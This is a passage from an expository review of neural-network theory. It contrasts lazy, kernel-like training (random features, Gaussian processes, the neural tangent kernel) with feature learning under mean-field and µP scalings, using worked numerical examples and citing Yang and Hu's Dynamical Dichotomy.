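# Feature learning versus random-feature behaviour in neural networks: what theory says about when networks learn hierarchies of features

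## Features, kernels and the question in dispute

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each neuron in them computes a feature, which is a function of the input that later layers use. In the usual textbook account, as in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the hidden layers convert the input into features that make the task easy, and the network learns these features from data. Theorists doubt that this always happens, because a network can also fit its data while its features barely change from their random initial state.

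In a plain layered network, the first hidden layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result. The next hidden layer does the same to what the first produced, and so on, until a last layer takes a weighted sum. With two hidden layers:

z₁ = φ(W₁x), z₂ = φ(W₂z₁), f(x) = W₃z₂.

The entries of z₁ and z₂ are the activations. Width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and depth is the number of layers. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. Each step measures the error on the training examples (the loss), computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

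### Kernel methods and random features

The standard of comparison is an older technique that learns no features at all. A kernel is a function k that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x by adding up its similarity to each training input, with a coefficient for each:

f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + … + c_N k(x_N, x).

Suppose two training inputs lie on a line, one at 0 with label +1 and one at 2 with label −1, and the kernel is the Gaussian k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). Each training point has similarity 1 to itself and 0.135 to the other. The coefficients that reproduce both labels are +1.157 and −1.157. A new point at 0.5 has similarity 0.882 to the first training point and 0.325 to the second, so the prediction is 1.157 × (0.882 − 0.325), or about 0.65. The prediction is positive because the new point is nearer the positive example. Fitting changed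 the coefficients but not k, so if k gives high similarity to the wrong pairs, only more data can correct the predictions.

Kernel methods scale poorly to large data sets because they need a similarity score for every pair of training examples. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht instead draw D random directions, project each input onto them, and take the cosine and sine of each result. The inner product of two inputs' feature vectors then approximates their kernel score, and the approximation improves quickly with D. For a given pair of inputs and D = 1,000, the chance of an error above 0.1 is at most 1.4%. Training only requires fitting one linear weight per feature, which takes little computation. This random-feature model amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay frozen at their random starting values.

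On a data set of 522,000 forest-cover records, Rahimi and Recht matched the 2.2% error of an exact kernel machine in 25 minutes instead of 44 hours. They used a second kind of random feature, which sorts inputs into the cells of randomly placed grids. With the cosine features, the error on the same test records was 11.6%. Frozen features can therefore do very well, but someone has to choose a family that suits the task.

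### The dispute

The question in dispute is whether training shapes a network's features or only reweights random ones. Ordinary training adjusts every layer and a random-feature model adjusts only the last, but this difference doesn't settle the question. In a very wide network, each weight may need to move only a tiny distance to change the output a great deal. When that happens, the whole network behaves like kernel regression with a kernel fixed at the start of training.

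In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeat an experiment by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach to illustrate both outcomes in one small network. A network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to reproduce the outputs of a network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. The runs differ only in a constant that multiplies the output. With the constant at 0.1, the hidden weights grow and gather around the directions that the three-neuron network uses, but at 30 they hardly move, although the loss still falls. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy.

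Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety reasons for wanting a theory of how networks learn. Such a theory might help explain biological intelligence, much as the steam engine led to thermodynamics. It could replace trial and error in designing and training models. And regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into features and the circuits that connect them, is one route to better oversight, but it still lacks a formal definition of a feature. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that interpretability researchers use the word loosely for parts of a network that match human concepts, while theorists' definitions are precise but hard to interpret.

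### Four tests for feature learning

In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) find "no consensus on the very definition of feature learning", even among theorists. Four tests for feature learning are in common use.

One test of feature learning is whether a network's activations change during training. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) applies this test to the last hidden layer as the width n goes to infinity. The network learns features if these activations move by an amount that does not shrink to zero. Under one common way of scaling the weights, each activation in a network with one hidden layer moves by about 1/√n, or about 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The output still changes by an amount of order 1, because it adds up n such movements, each multiplied by an output weight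 of about 1/√n (n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1). By this test, such a network learns no features, however well it fits the data.

Another test counts a network as learning features if its neural tangent kernel (NTK) changes during training. The NTK of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients, where an input's gradient lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. When this value is high, a training step on one input also shifts the output on the other. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) adds a stricter version, which counts features as useful only if the kernel fits the task better than it did at the start. Fit is measured by yᵀKy / (‖K‖‖y‖²), where y is the list of labels and K is the table of kernel values. It is large when examples with the same label have high kernel values.

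A third test comes from Bayesian theory. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, start with a prior distribution in which the weights are drawn independently at random, and use the training data to update it to a posterior. If the width N goes to infinity while the number of training examples P stays fixed, the network becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that a kernel describes completely. In this limit the hidden weights keep their prior distribution whatever the labels are, and only the last layer learns. This happens because the term that holds the hidden layers to their prior grows with N, while the term that contains the labels grows with P. By this test, feature learning is any departure from the limit, and Helias and colleagues study it by letting P and N grow together in a fixed ratio.

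The last test counts a network as having learned features if it needs fewer examples than a fixed kernel to predict equally well. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, define a "feature learning gap" as the test error of a kernel method built on the network's NTK minus the test error of the trained network, with the same number of examples for both. They treat the gap as a measure of how good the features are, separate from how far the features moved. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) requires both that the features change in training and that the resulting features suit the target, the function that generates the labels. A method whose features suited the target from the start doesn't meet this requirement, because "no features are learned, they are only used".

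### Where the tests disagree

These tests can give different answers about the same network. Yang and Hu mention a simple case, a network with one hidden layer, a single input number and no nonlinear function, so that f(x) is the sum of vᵢuᵢx over the neurons. Only the first-layer weights uᵢ are trained. With suitable scaling, training changes the hidden activations uᵢx by an amount that does not vanish at infinite width. But the gradient of the output with respect to uᵢ is vᵢx, which training does not change, so the NTK is constant and the network predicts exactly as a fixed-kernel method does. The network passes the activation test but fails both the NTK test and the test of data saved.

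Training can also change activations without changing the similarities between them. Suppose a layer has two features with values (a, b) and training turns them into (−b, a) for every input. Every activation changes, but all inner products stay the same, and a new last layer trained on the rotated features would do no better than one trained on the originals. Yang and Hu prove that activations cannot change in this way alone in the infinitely wide networks they classify, at least for the two types of activation function their theorem covers.

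Corti and colleagues study a less artificial case, Bayesian networks with one hidden layer in which the width N and the number of examples are both large and in fixed proportion. When the network fits its training labels exactly, the similarity between two examples in the hidden layer shifts by only about 1/N. The label-dependent part of the shift is positive for two examples of the same class and negative for two of different classes. Summed over all pairs, these small shifts move the two classes apart by an amount that does not vanish as N grows. In calculations on 1,000 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the separation peaks at a particular level of training noise, and the peak almost disappears when the labels are random, so the change reflects the task. The hidden weights also become correlated with one another, unlike in the Gaussian-process limit.

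Even so, the average prediction of these networks is that of a Gaussian process with the original kernel multiplied by a constant. Multiplying every similarity score in the two-point example by ten divides the fitted coefficients by ten and leaves the prediction at 0.65. If the method allows for noise in the labels, the constant changes how closely the predictions follow the labels, but not which inputs count as similar. The internal features have therefore changed in a way that depends on the task, but someone who saw only the average predictions would have little reason to suspect it.

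Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, found a disagreement in the opposite direction. They take a network with m hidden neurons, let each neuron's weights shift from their starting values by about m^(−1/4), and multiply each shift by a random sign. When the output is expanded in powers of the shifts, the linear term, which the NTK describes, averages to zero over the signs and typically has size m^(−1/4). The signs do not affect the quadratic term, because they square to 1, and it stays at order 1. Each neuron's movement vanishes as the width grows, so the network fails the activation test. Yet if the inputs spread fairly evenly over all directions, the number of examples that guarantees the network will learn certain polynomials is lower than the NTK's by a factor of about d, the number of input coordinates. This compares two upper bounds, so it does not prove that the NTK needs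 the extra data.

According to Simon and colleagues, everyone agrees that feature learning requires, at minimum, that the hidden activations for a given input change from their starting values. This rules out random-feature models and the infinite-width limit in which each activation moves by only about 1/√n, since that movement shrinks to zero as the width n grows. This requirement is weak, and networks trained on shuffled labels can also meet it. A claim that a network "learns features" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test its author has in mind.

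### Learning in sequence and learning in a hierarchy

Deep networks are often said to build up features in stages. Göring and colleagues cite the best-known evidence, pictures of what neurons in image networks respond to, which progress from edges to textures, object parts and whole objects. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) assume that networks organize information in a hierarchy that mirrors the data, and want interpretability tools to follow the same structure. But two different things can look like learning in stages.

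One is learning in sequence, where a network learns some parts of the task before others. This does not require a hierarchy. Saxe and colleagues exactly solved a case in 2014, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, where deep linear networks learn the separate patterns that link inputs to outputs one after another, strongest first. These networks have several layers but no nonlinear function, and none of the patterns is built from another. Learning in sequence does not require feature learning either. In the two-point example, gradient descent with the fixed kernel removes error that the two points share faster than error that has opposite signs at the two points.

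Saying that a network learns hierarchically is a stronger claim. It means that features already adapted to the task make later features easier to find. Deeper layers compute functions of shallower ones in any layered network, including one with random weights, so that alone does not make learning hierarchical. Suppose that an input has 100 coordinates, that q is a sum of products of pairs of coordinates, and that the label is q². As a function of the input, the label is a polynomial of degree four, and there are about 4.4 million possible terms of that degree. There are only 5,050 possible terms in q, and once a network has formed q, it only has to square one number. However, the training data do not include q, so gradient descent has to find it from labels that give only its square.

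## The view that wide networks act as fixed kernels

In the simplest account of how neural networks learn, a wide network fits its labels as kernel regression does, without having to find an intermediate quantity such as q. The kernel is determined by the network's architecture and the variance of its initial weights. This is a theorem for infinitely wide networks under a common way of scaling the weights, and it made several old problems about training solvable. It also implies that such networks are severely limited in what they can learn from a realistic amount of data.

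### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = (v₁φ(u₁·x) + … + vₙφ(uₙ·x)) / √n,

where uᵢ lists the incoming weights of neuron i and vᵢ is its output weight. Let every weight start as an independent random number with mean zero, on a scale that makes vᵢ and uᵢ·x about 1 in size. Before training, the output for an input x is a sum of n independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a bell curve as n grows. The outputs for several inputs become jointly Gaussian in the same way, and the untrained network becomes a random draw from a Gaussian process. The kernel of this process is the average of φ(u·x)φ(u·x′) over random neurons.

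*Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1996) established this limit to show that Bayesians need not restrict a network's size to avoid overfitting. Williams's *Computing with infinite networks* called Neal's argument an existence proof because it did not supply the kernel, and then calculated the kernel for certain nonlinearities and weight distributions. Given the kernel, an infinite network's predictions can be computed in time that grows as the cube of the number of training examples.

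Neal also saw a drawback. With Gaussian weights, each hidden neuron contributes a negligible share of the output, so the neurons "do not represent 'hidden features'" (quoted in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, 2022). He obtained quite different limits by drawing the output weights from heavy-tailed distributions, which produce very large values more often than a Gaussian does.

### From gradient descent to kernel regression

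The Gaussian process describes a network before training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that governs training by gradient descent. Write θ for the list of all the weights, θ₀ for their starting values, and g(x) for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. If the weights move only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the output well:

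f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but not in x. It is a linear model whose features are the entries of g(x), one for each weight, and these features keep their initial values.

Now let the loss be half the sum of squared errors on N training examples. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) g(xᵢ).

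The output for any input x changes at the rate g(x)·dθ/dt, which gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′).

K is the NTK, and this last equation is exact for a network of any width if K is computed from the current weights at each moment. The only approximation is holding K fixed at its initial value.

With K fixed, the list e of training errors obeys de/dt = −Ke, where K now stands for the table of kernel values between training examples. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue λ. The part of the error with that pattern shrinks as exp(−λt). In the earlier two-point example, the table has 1 on the diagonal and 0.1353 off it. Equal errors on the two points have eigenvalue 1.1353, and errors of equal size but opposite sign have eigenvalue 0.8647. The labels are +1 and −1, so a model that starts from zero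 output has errors of the second kind, which shrink as exp(−0.8647t). Adding up the changes over all of training gives each point a coefficient of size 1/0.8647 = 1.157, the same value that kernel regression gave.

In general, if K has no zero eigenvalues, training ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀(x) is the starting output for x, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, y lists the labels, and the f₀ in brackets lists the starting outputs on the training set. If the starting outputs are zero, this is exactly kernel regression with the NTK. If they aren't, the random starting function leaves behind an offset that vanishes at the training points.

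### Why the kernel hardly changes

The network with one hidden layer shows why K stays near its starting value. With n = 10,000, the factor 1/√n is 0.01. At the start, the output is a sum of 10,000 terms of size about 0.01 with random signs. Most of them cancel, leaving an output of about 1.

Gradient descent moves each output weight in the direction that reduces the loss, so the effects add up instead of cancelling as they would if the signs were random. If the activations are about 1 in size, changing the output by 1 requires each vᵢ to move by only 0.01, about 1% of its starting size.

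The terms the Taylor expansion leaves out are much smaller. Suppose the hidden weights also move by about 0.01. The products of the two movements contribute at most about 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 per neuron, or 0.01 in total, compared with a change of 1 from the linear terms. With a million neurons, the same calculation gives 0.001.

For this network the NTK is

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ·x)φ(uᵢ·x′) + (x·x′)(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ²φ′(uᵢ·x)φ′(uᵢ·x′).

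Both sums are averages over thousands of neurons, so they are nearly the same for every random start, and changing each weight by 1% alters them by only a few percent. The first sum comes from training the output weights and equals Neal's kernel in the limit. The second comes from training the hidden weights, so a lazy network, unlike one with frozen hidden layers, uses changes in its hidden weights to help fit the data, even though no single activation changes much.

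Jacot and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of layers, with the data and the training time fixed and the widths going to infinity one layer after another. The NTK converges to a kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and it remains equal to that kernel throughout training. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity.

They also compared finite networks with the limit. Over 200 training steps, the kernel of a four-layer network of width 10,000 stayed almost fixed, while at width 500 it grew visibly. When they fitted four points on a circle, even networks of width 50 produced a range of functions close to the one the limit predicts. Narrower networks also appeared to train faster than the theory predicts, probably because their kernels grow. These are small tests of whether the equations describe training, and they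 don't show whether the limit describes networks that perform well.

### What the fixed kernel explains

A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor solution. With a fixed kernel, however, every component of the error shrinks exponentially, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) recounts. If that eigenvalue is positive, the training loss goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues prove that it is positive in the infinite-width limit when the training inputs are distinct points on a sphere, the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

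Other researchers turned this argument into theorems about finite networks. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of proofs that gradient descent converges exponentially fast once the width passes a threshold, which successive papers lowered. These were among the first proofs that ordinary training of nonlinear networks succeeds. But a positive smallest eigenvalue guarantees a fit to any labels, including random ones, so this part of the theory cannot explain why networks predict well on new data.

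Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's leading eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the infinite-width limit. The largest was 0.0457, for a nearly constant function, and the next was 0.00108. Error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt), so it halves in about 15 units of training time for the first and about 640 for the second. Components with small eigenvalues are often noisier, which is a reason to stop training early.

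The same spectrum determines how much a kernel method learns from N examples. If training includes a penalty ρ on large coefficients, the method recovers roughly a fraction λ/(λ + ρ/N) of the target's component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, according to *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021). An eigenfunction is the counterpart of an eigenvector for the whole distribution of inputs. With ρ = 1 and 1,000 examples, the method recovers 91% of a component with eigenvalue 0.01 and only 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.0001. Mei and colleagues prove a sharper version in which the many small eigenvalues together act as an additional penalty, so the formula remains useful even when ρ is zero.

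Theorists can use these results to predict test error for any target, given the kernel and the data distribution. Simon and colleagues show that such predictions closely match experiments. The theory also reproduces double descent, in which test error rises as a model nears the size where it can just fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. No comparably general calculation exists for networks whose features change.

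### The limit on what a fixed kernel can learn

The same calculation shows how much data a fixed kernel needs. Ghorbani and colleagues consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and kernels whose value depends only on the angle between two inputs. The NTK of an infinitely wide fully connected network of any depth, in which each neuron receives input from the whole layer below, is such a kernel. Rotating all the inputs together leaves the kernel unchanged, so it has the same eigenvalue for every polynomial pattern of a given degree and does not favour the target's pattern over others of the same degree.

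There are a great many patterns to choose from. Counting only polynomials of degree k that are uncorrelated with all those of lower degree, the number of independent ones is

B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) × C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For fixed k, this grows as dᵏ. In 100 dimensions there are 100 patterns of degree one, 5,049 of degree two, 171,600 of degree three and about 4.4 million of degree four.

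A kernel prediction is a weighted sum of N functions, one for each training input. Its degree-k part lies in a subspace of at most N dimensions within the B(d, k)-dimensional space of degree-k functions. Because the training inputs point in random directions, this subspace has no special relation to the target, and on average it can capture at most a fraction N/B(d, k) of the variance of a degree-k target. In 100 dimensions, 10,000 examples can capture on average at most 5.8% of the variance of a degree-3 target, even with the best possible coefficients.

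Ghorbani and colleagues make this precise for large d. If the number of examples lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either end, no kernel of this type can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ, and kernel regression reaches that error. The target x₁³ − 3x₁, for example, depends on only one coordinate, but a kernel method needs about d³ examples before it predicts better than a constant. Mei and colleagues extend the theory to inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and to other distributions under certain conditions on the kernel's spectrum.

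The number of neurons imposes a similar limit on models with frozen features. In simulations with up to 100 input dimensions, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a random-feature model on a simple quadratic target, the sum of half the squared coordinates minus the sum of the other half. The model did no better than predicting a constant. A model whose features come from linearizing the network in its hidden weights learned the quadratic but failed on a cubic. It can fit polynomials one degree higher because it has d trainable numbers per neuron instead of one, where d is the input dimension. A network with freely chosen hidden weights can approximate both targets with a number of neurons proportional to d. Mei and colleagues prove that when neurons and examples are both limited, the smaller number determines the error of a random-feature model, so adding neurons far beyond the number of examples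 barely reduces the error.

Making the network deeper does not remove the barrier. In the earlier q² example, the hidden layers of a lazy fully connected network never form q. If the 100-dimensional inputs are spread evenly, the network needs on the order of millions of examples to learn the label's degree-four part, whether it has two layers or twenty.

A network whose weights move freely during training can do much better on some of these targets. When the target is the output of a single neuron, gradient descent on one neuron learns it from about d log d examples, under technical conditions that Ghorbani and colleagues take from earlier work. If the nonlinearity is not a polynomial, no fixed power of d examples is enough to make a kernel method's error vanish.

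These results assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the kernel is rotation-invariant. Photographs are not distributed this way, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, does not have a rotation-invariant kernel. Ghorbani and colleagues expect that the task would be easier if the inputs lay close to a lower-dimensional subspace, whose dimension would then replace d.

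### Lazy training without width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the behaviour behind these theorems is not specific to neural networks and owes less to their size than to a choice of scale. They write a model as a function h of its weights w, and compare how fast the loss falls with how fast the model's derivative Dh changes. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the derivative has changed noticeably. For squared error, a sufficient condition is that

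κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h(w₀) − y is the starting error and D²h is the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope Dh changes as the weights move.

Multiplying the model's output by a constant α multiplies its second derivative by α and its squared slope by α². If the starting output is zero, the starting error doesn't change, so κ falls as 1/α. Almost any smooth model therefore becomes lazy when α is large enough. Chizat and colleagues prove that over a fixed training time, the weights move by at most an amount proportional to 1/α, and the model's output stays within a similar distance of the linearized model's output. The starting output can easily be made zero, for instance by subtracting the starting function from the model.

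A model with a single weight shows the effect. Its output is α(w² − 1), the weight starts at w = 1, and the label is 1. The initial slope and the second derivative are both 2α, so κ = 1/(2α). With α = 1, the weight must rise to 1.41 for the output to match the label, which increases the slope by 41%. With α = 100, the weight must rise only to 1.005, and the slope increases by 0.5%. A straight line then closely approximates the model throughout training, even though the model has no width.

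Wide networks become lazy for the same reason. For a network with one hidden layer whose output is a sum over n neurons multiplied by a factor s, Chizat and colleagues bound the average κ by roughly 1/√n + 1/(ns). With s = 1/√n and n = 10,000, both terms are 0.01. With s = 1/n, the second term stays at 1 however wide the network is, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. Infinite width therefore leads to a fixed kernel only with a particular scaling.

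The 200-neuron experiment that Simon and colleagues repeat illustrates the same point at a fixed width. The network's output is the average over its neurons times a multiplier, so the 1/√n scaling corresponds to a multiplier of √200, or about 14. That is about half the multiplier that made training lazy (30) and about 140 times the one that made it rich (0.1). The original experiment, by Chizat and colleagues, used 20 neurons and 15 training points, and varied the size of the starting weights instead of the multiplier. This has the same effect, because doubling every weight in such a network multiplies its output by four.

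In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, test error grew with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model. Chizat and colleagues then turned to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and to VGG-11, a convolutional network. As they raised the output multiplier from 1 to 10 million, accuracy dropped significantly and then levelled off. Finally they trained widened versions of VGG-11 and of ResNet-18, a more modern convolutional network, in both ways:

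| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The large gap in test accuracy could have causes other than poor features. The lazy networks did not fit their training data, although they had far more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues trace a similar failure in the unwidened VGG-11 to a badly conditioned linearized model, in which some components of the error shrink extremely slowly. Other fixed-feature methods they list for comparison reached 82% to 84% accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lazy training does not explain these two networks' usual accuracy, but much weaker evidence that fixed features perform poorly in general.

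### The kernel as a baseline

Chizat and colleagues accept that standard random weights make a network lazy as all its layers grow without bound, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from this limit. In a recent review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) similarly say that real networks often operate far from the lazy limit, though they describe it as a useful bridge between linear regression and nonlinear networks.

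Defenders of the kernel view can keep the theory without claiming that it describes the best networks. Simon and colleagues doubt that the lazy limit is the right one to study, yet they compare such solvable cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. Real systems are more complicated, but the simple cases show which effects to look for, and a complete theory would have to reproduce these cases. Bayesian theorists such as Helias and colleagues already use the Gaussian process in this way.

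Ghorbani and colleagues give another reason not to dismiss the kernel view. Neural networks can represent far more functions than their linearized versions, but gradient descent reaches only some of them. Whether the extra capacity helps also depends on the target, the input distribution and the number of examples. Showing that changes in the features during training made a difference therefore requires a comparison on a particular task.

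Comparing a network with a fixed kernel can show how much of its performance depends on feature learning. Suppose that a fully connected network learns x₁³ − 3x₁ almost perfectly from 10,000 evenly spread examples in 100 dimensions. A fixed rotation-invariant kernel could account for only about 6% of the target's variance, so the rest must come from changes in the network's features. For photographs, researchers cannot get this figure by simply counting polynomials, so they have to calculate it from the network's own kernel on those images.

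## The view that scaling choices decide whether features are learned

The fixed-kernel theorem depends on infinite width and on a particular way of scaling the weights. Under a different scaling, the features of an infinitely wide network can change as much as those of a small one. On this view, laziness comes from how researchers scale a network up. Simon and colleagues report that theorists now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

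### Dividing the output by the width

Take the earlier network with one hidden layer, but divide its output by n instead of √n:

f(x) = (v₁φ(u₁·x) + … + vₙφ(uₙ·x)) / n.

The output is now an average over neurons. At the start, each term is about 1 in size with a random sign, so with 10,000 neurons the average is about 0.01 in size. To reach a label of 1, the terms must rise by about 1 on average, so a typical neuron's contribution has to change by about as much as its starting size, however many neurons there are. Under the 1/√n scaling, a change of 0.01 per neuron was enough with 10,000 neurons.

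The learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient at each training step, has to change as well. Dividing the output by n also divides every gradient by n, so at a fixed learning rate the weights of a very wide network would hardly move. Theorists therefore multiply the learning rate by n. For one training example (x, y) and squared error, a step then changes each neuron's weights by

η(y − f(x))φ(u·x) for v, and η(y − f(x))vφ′(u·x)x for u,

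where η is a constant. The width n does not appear in either expression.

Each neuron's change depends only on its own weights, the training example and the network's error, and each neuron contributes only 1/n of the output. In the limit, a theorist can therefore ignore individual neurons and follow the distribution of the pairs (u, v) across the layer. The output is the average of vφ(u·x) over that distribution. Physicists call this kind of description mean-field. Simon and colleagues trace the idea to 2018 papers by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden and by Chizat and Bach, and to a 2019 paper by Mei and co-authors.

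Yang and Hu work through a simple case, a linear network with one input number. Each hidden unit's input weight u and output weight v start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the only training example be x = 1 with label 1, and let the learning rate η be 0.5. The infinitely wide network starts with output 0, so the error is 1. One step changes u to u + 0.5v and v to v + 0.5u. Because the average of uv is zero, the average product of the new weights is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the network now fits its label. Every hidden activation has moved by 0.5v, even though the width is infinite. The neural tangent kernel for this input, which here is the average of u² + v², has risen from 2 to 2.5.

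### A scale from lazy to rich

A deeper network has a multiplier and a starting weight size for every layer, and it isn't obvious which combinations work. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows with a short, non-rigorous calculation that sensible training leaves only one real choice. The model has three weight matrices and no nonlinear function:

h₁ = g₁W₁x, h₂ = g₂W₂h₁, h₃ = g₃W₃h₂.

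Here h₃ is the output, each g is a fixed multiplier, and the entries of each W start as random numbers with standard deviation σ₁, σ₂ or σ₃. Both hidden layers have width n.

Karkada asks that training meet three criteria. The output should change by an amount that does not depend on the network's width. The change in each layer should help lower the loss, again by an amount independent of width. A substantial share of the change in each layer should come from that layer's own weight update, so that no layer is effectively frozen.

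There are nine quantities to choose: three multipliers, three starting sizes, and the amounts by which h₁, h₂ and h₃ change in a step. The first criterion fixes one of them and the second fixes three. The third fixes two, because the first layer meets it automatically. Requiring the hidden activations to be about 1 in size at the start fixes two more. This leaves one choice, which is how much the hidden layers change in a step.

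This choice controls how far the hidden layers move. Let D be the length of the change in h₂, and G the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to h₂. Gradient descent moves h₂ roughly against this gradient, so the loss falls by about D × G. The second criterion requires this product to be about 1, so D ≈ 1/G. The gradient reaches h₂ through the output weights, which gives G ≈ g₃σ₃√n. The criteria for the output layer make g₃ about 1/√n, so G ≈ σ₃ and D ≈ 1/σ₃. The starting output is also about g₃σ₃√n, or σ₃, so the hidden layers move in inverse proportion to its size.

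The starting output should not grow with the width, so D must be at least about 1. Nor should D exceed √n, the length of h₂ itself, because larger updates would amplify the gradients and make training unstable. Karkada writes D as nʳ and calls r the richness, which runs from 0 to 1/2. At r = 0 the network is in the lazy NTK limit. At r = 1/2 it follows the maximal update parametrization, or µP, in which every layer's features change as much as stability allows. Leaving out constant factors, the calculation gives these sizes:

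| Richness r | Change per activation, n = 10,000 | Change per activation, n = 1,000,000 | Starting output, n = 10,000 | Starting output, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 (µP) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Behaviour changes smoothly along the scale at any finite width, but it jumps at infinite width because the change in each activation shrinks to zero for every r below 1/2.

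The richness scale also helps interpret experiments with output multipliers. An experimenter who starts from the NTK scaling and widens the network while keeping the multiplier fixed unintentionally changes the richness, a problem Karkada finds in earlier work. Holding the richness fixed requires changing the multiplier with the width.

Karkada's calculation covers a single training example and the first steps of training. To test it on a more realistic network, Karkada trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs. Training behaved well for r between 0 and 1/2. Outside that range it diverged or became very slow, and the problem was worse in wider networks.

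### The Dynamical Dichotomy

Yang and Hu had already proved a more general version. They consider fully connected networks with any number of hidden layers, trained by gradient descent on one example at a time. In a network of width n, each layer has a multiplier n⁻ᵃ and starting weights with standard deviation n⁻ᵇ, where a and b can differ between layers. The learning rate is proportional to n⁻ᶜ and is the same for every layer. This family includes the NTK, mean-field and standard parametrizations. Yang and Hu exclude unstable choices, in which activations or outputs grow without limit as the network widens, and trivial ones, in which the output never changes during training.

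Under their Dynamical Dichotomy theorem, every remaining choice leads to exactly one of two infinite-width limits. Either the activations of the last hidden layer change by an amount that does not vanish, or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. The exponents a, b and c determine a number s such that these activations change by about n⁻ˢ. Stability requires s to be at least zero. The network learns features if s is zero, while for any positive s the changes vanish and the linear approximation becomes exact.

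The theorem rules out some intermediate theories that might seem natural. For example, Yang and Hu show that no choice of scaling in their family gives an infinite-width limit that extends the NTK by keeping the next term of the Taylor expansion.

The theorem applies only when the nonlinear function is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, the function that sets negative inputs to zero. This excludes linear networks, including the earlier case in which training changes only the first-layer weights, so that the activations move while the kernel stays fixed. The input dimension and the number of training steps must also stay fixed as the width goes to infinity. Yang and Hu mention a toy model that leaves the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width, which is consistent with the theorem because the number of steps is not fixed.

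Most large networks are trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, prove that lazy training can still occur with this rescaling. The same dichotomy between feature learning and kernel limits holds for Adam and similar methods, except that the equation for the kernel limit is no longer linear.

### Why standard scaling ends in a kernel limit

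Programmers usually use the standard parametrization, which starts each weight with a variance of about one over the number of inputs to its neuron and uses one learning rate for the whole network. Yang and Hu use a linear network with output V·(Wh) to show what goes wrong with this parametrization at large width. The first hidden layer h has n activations of size about 1, and the entries of W and V are about 1/√n.

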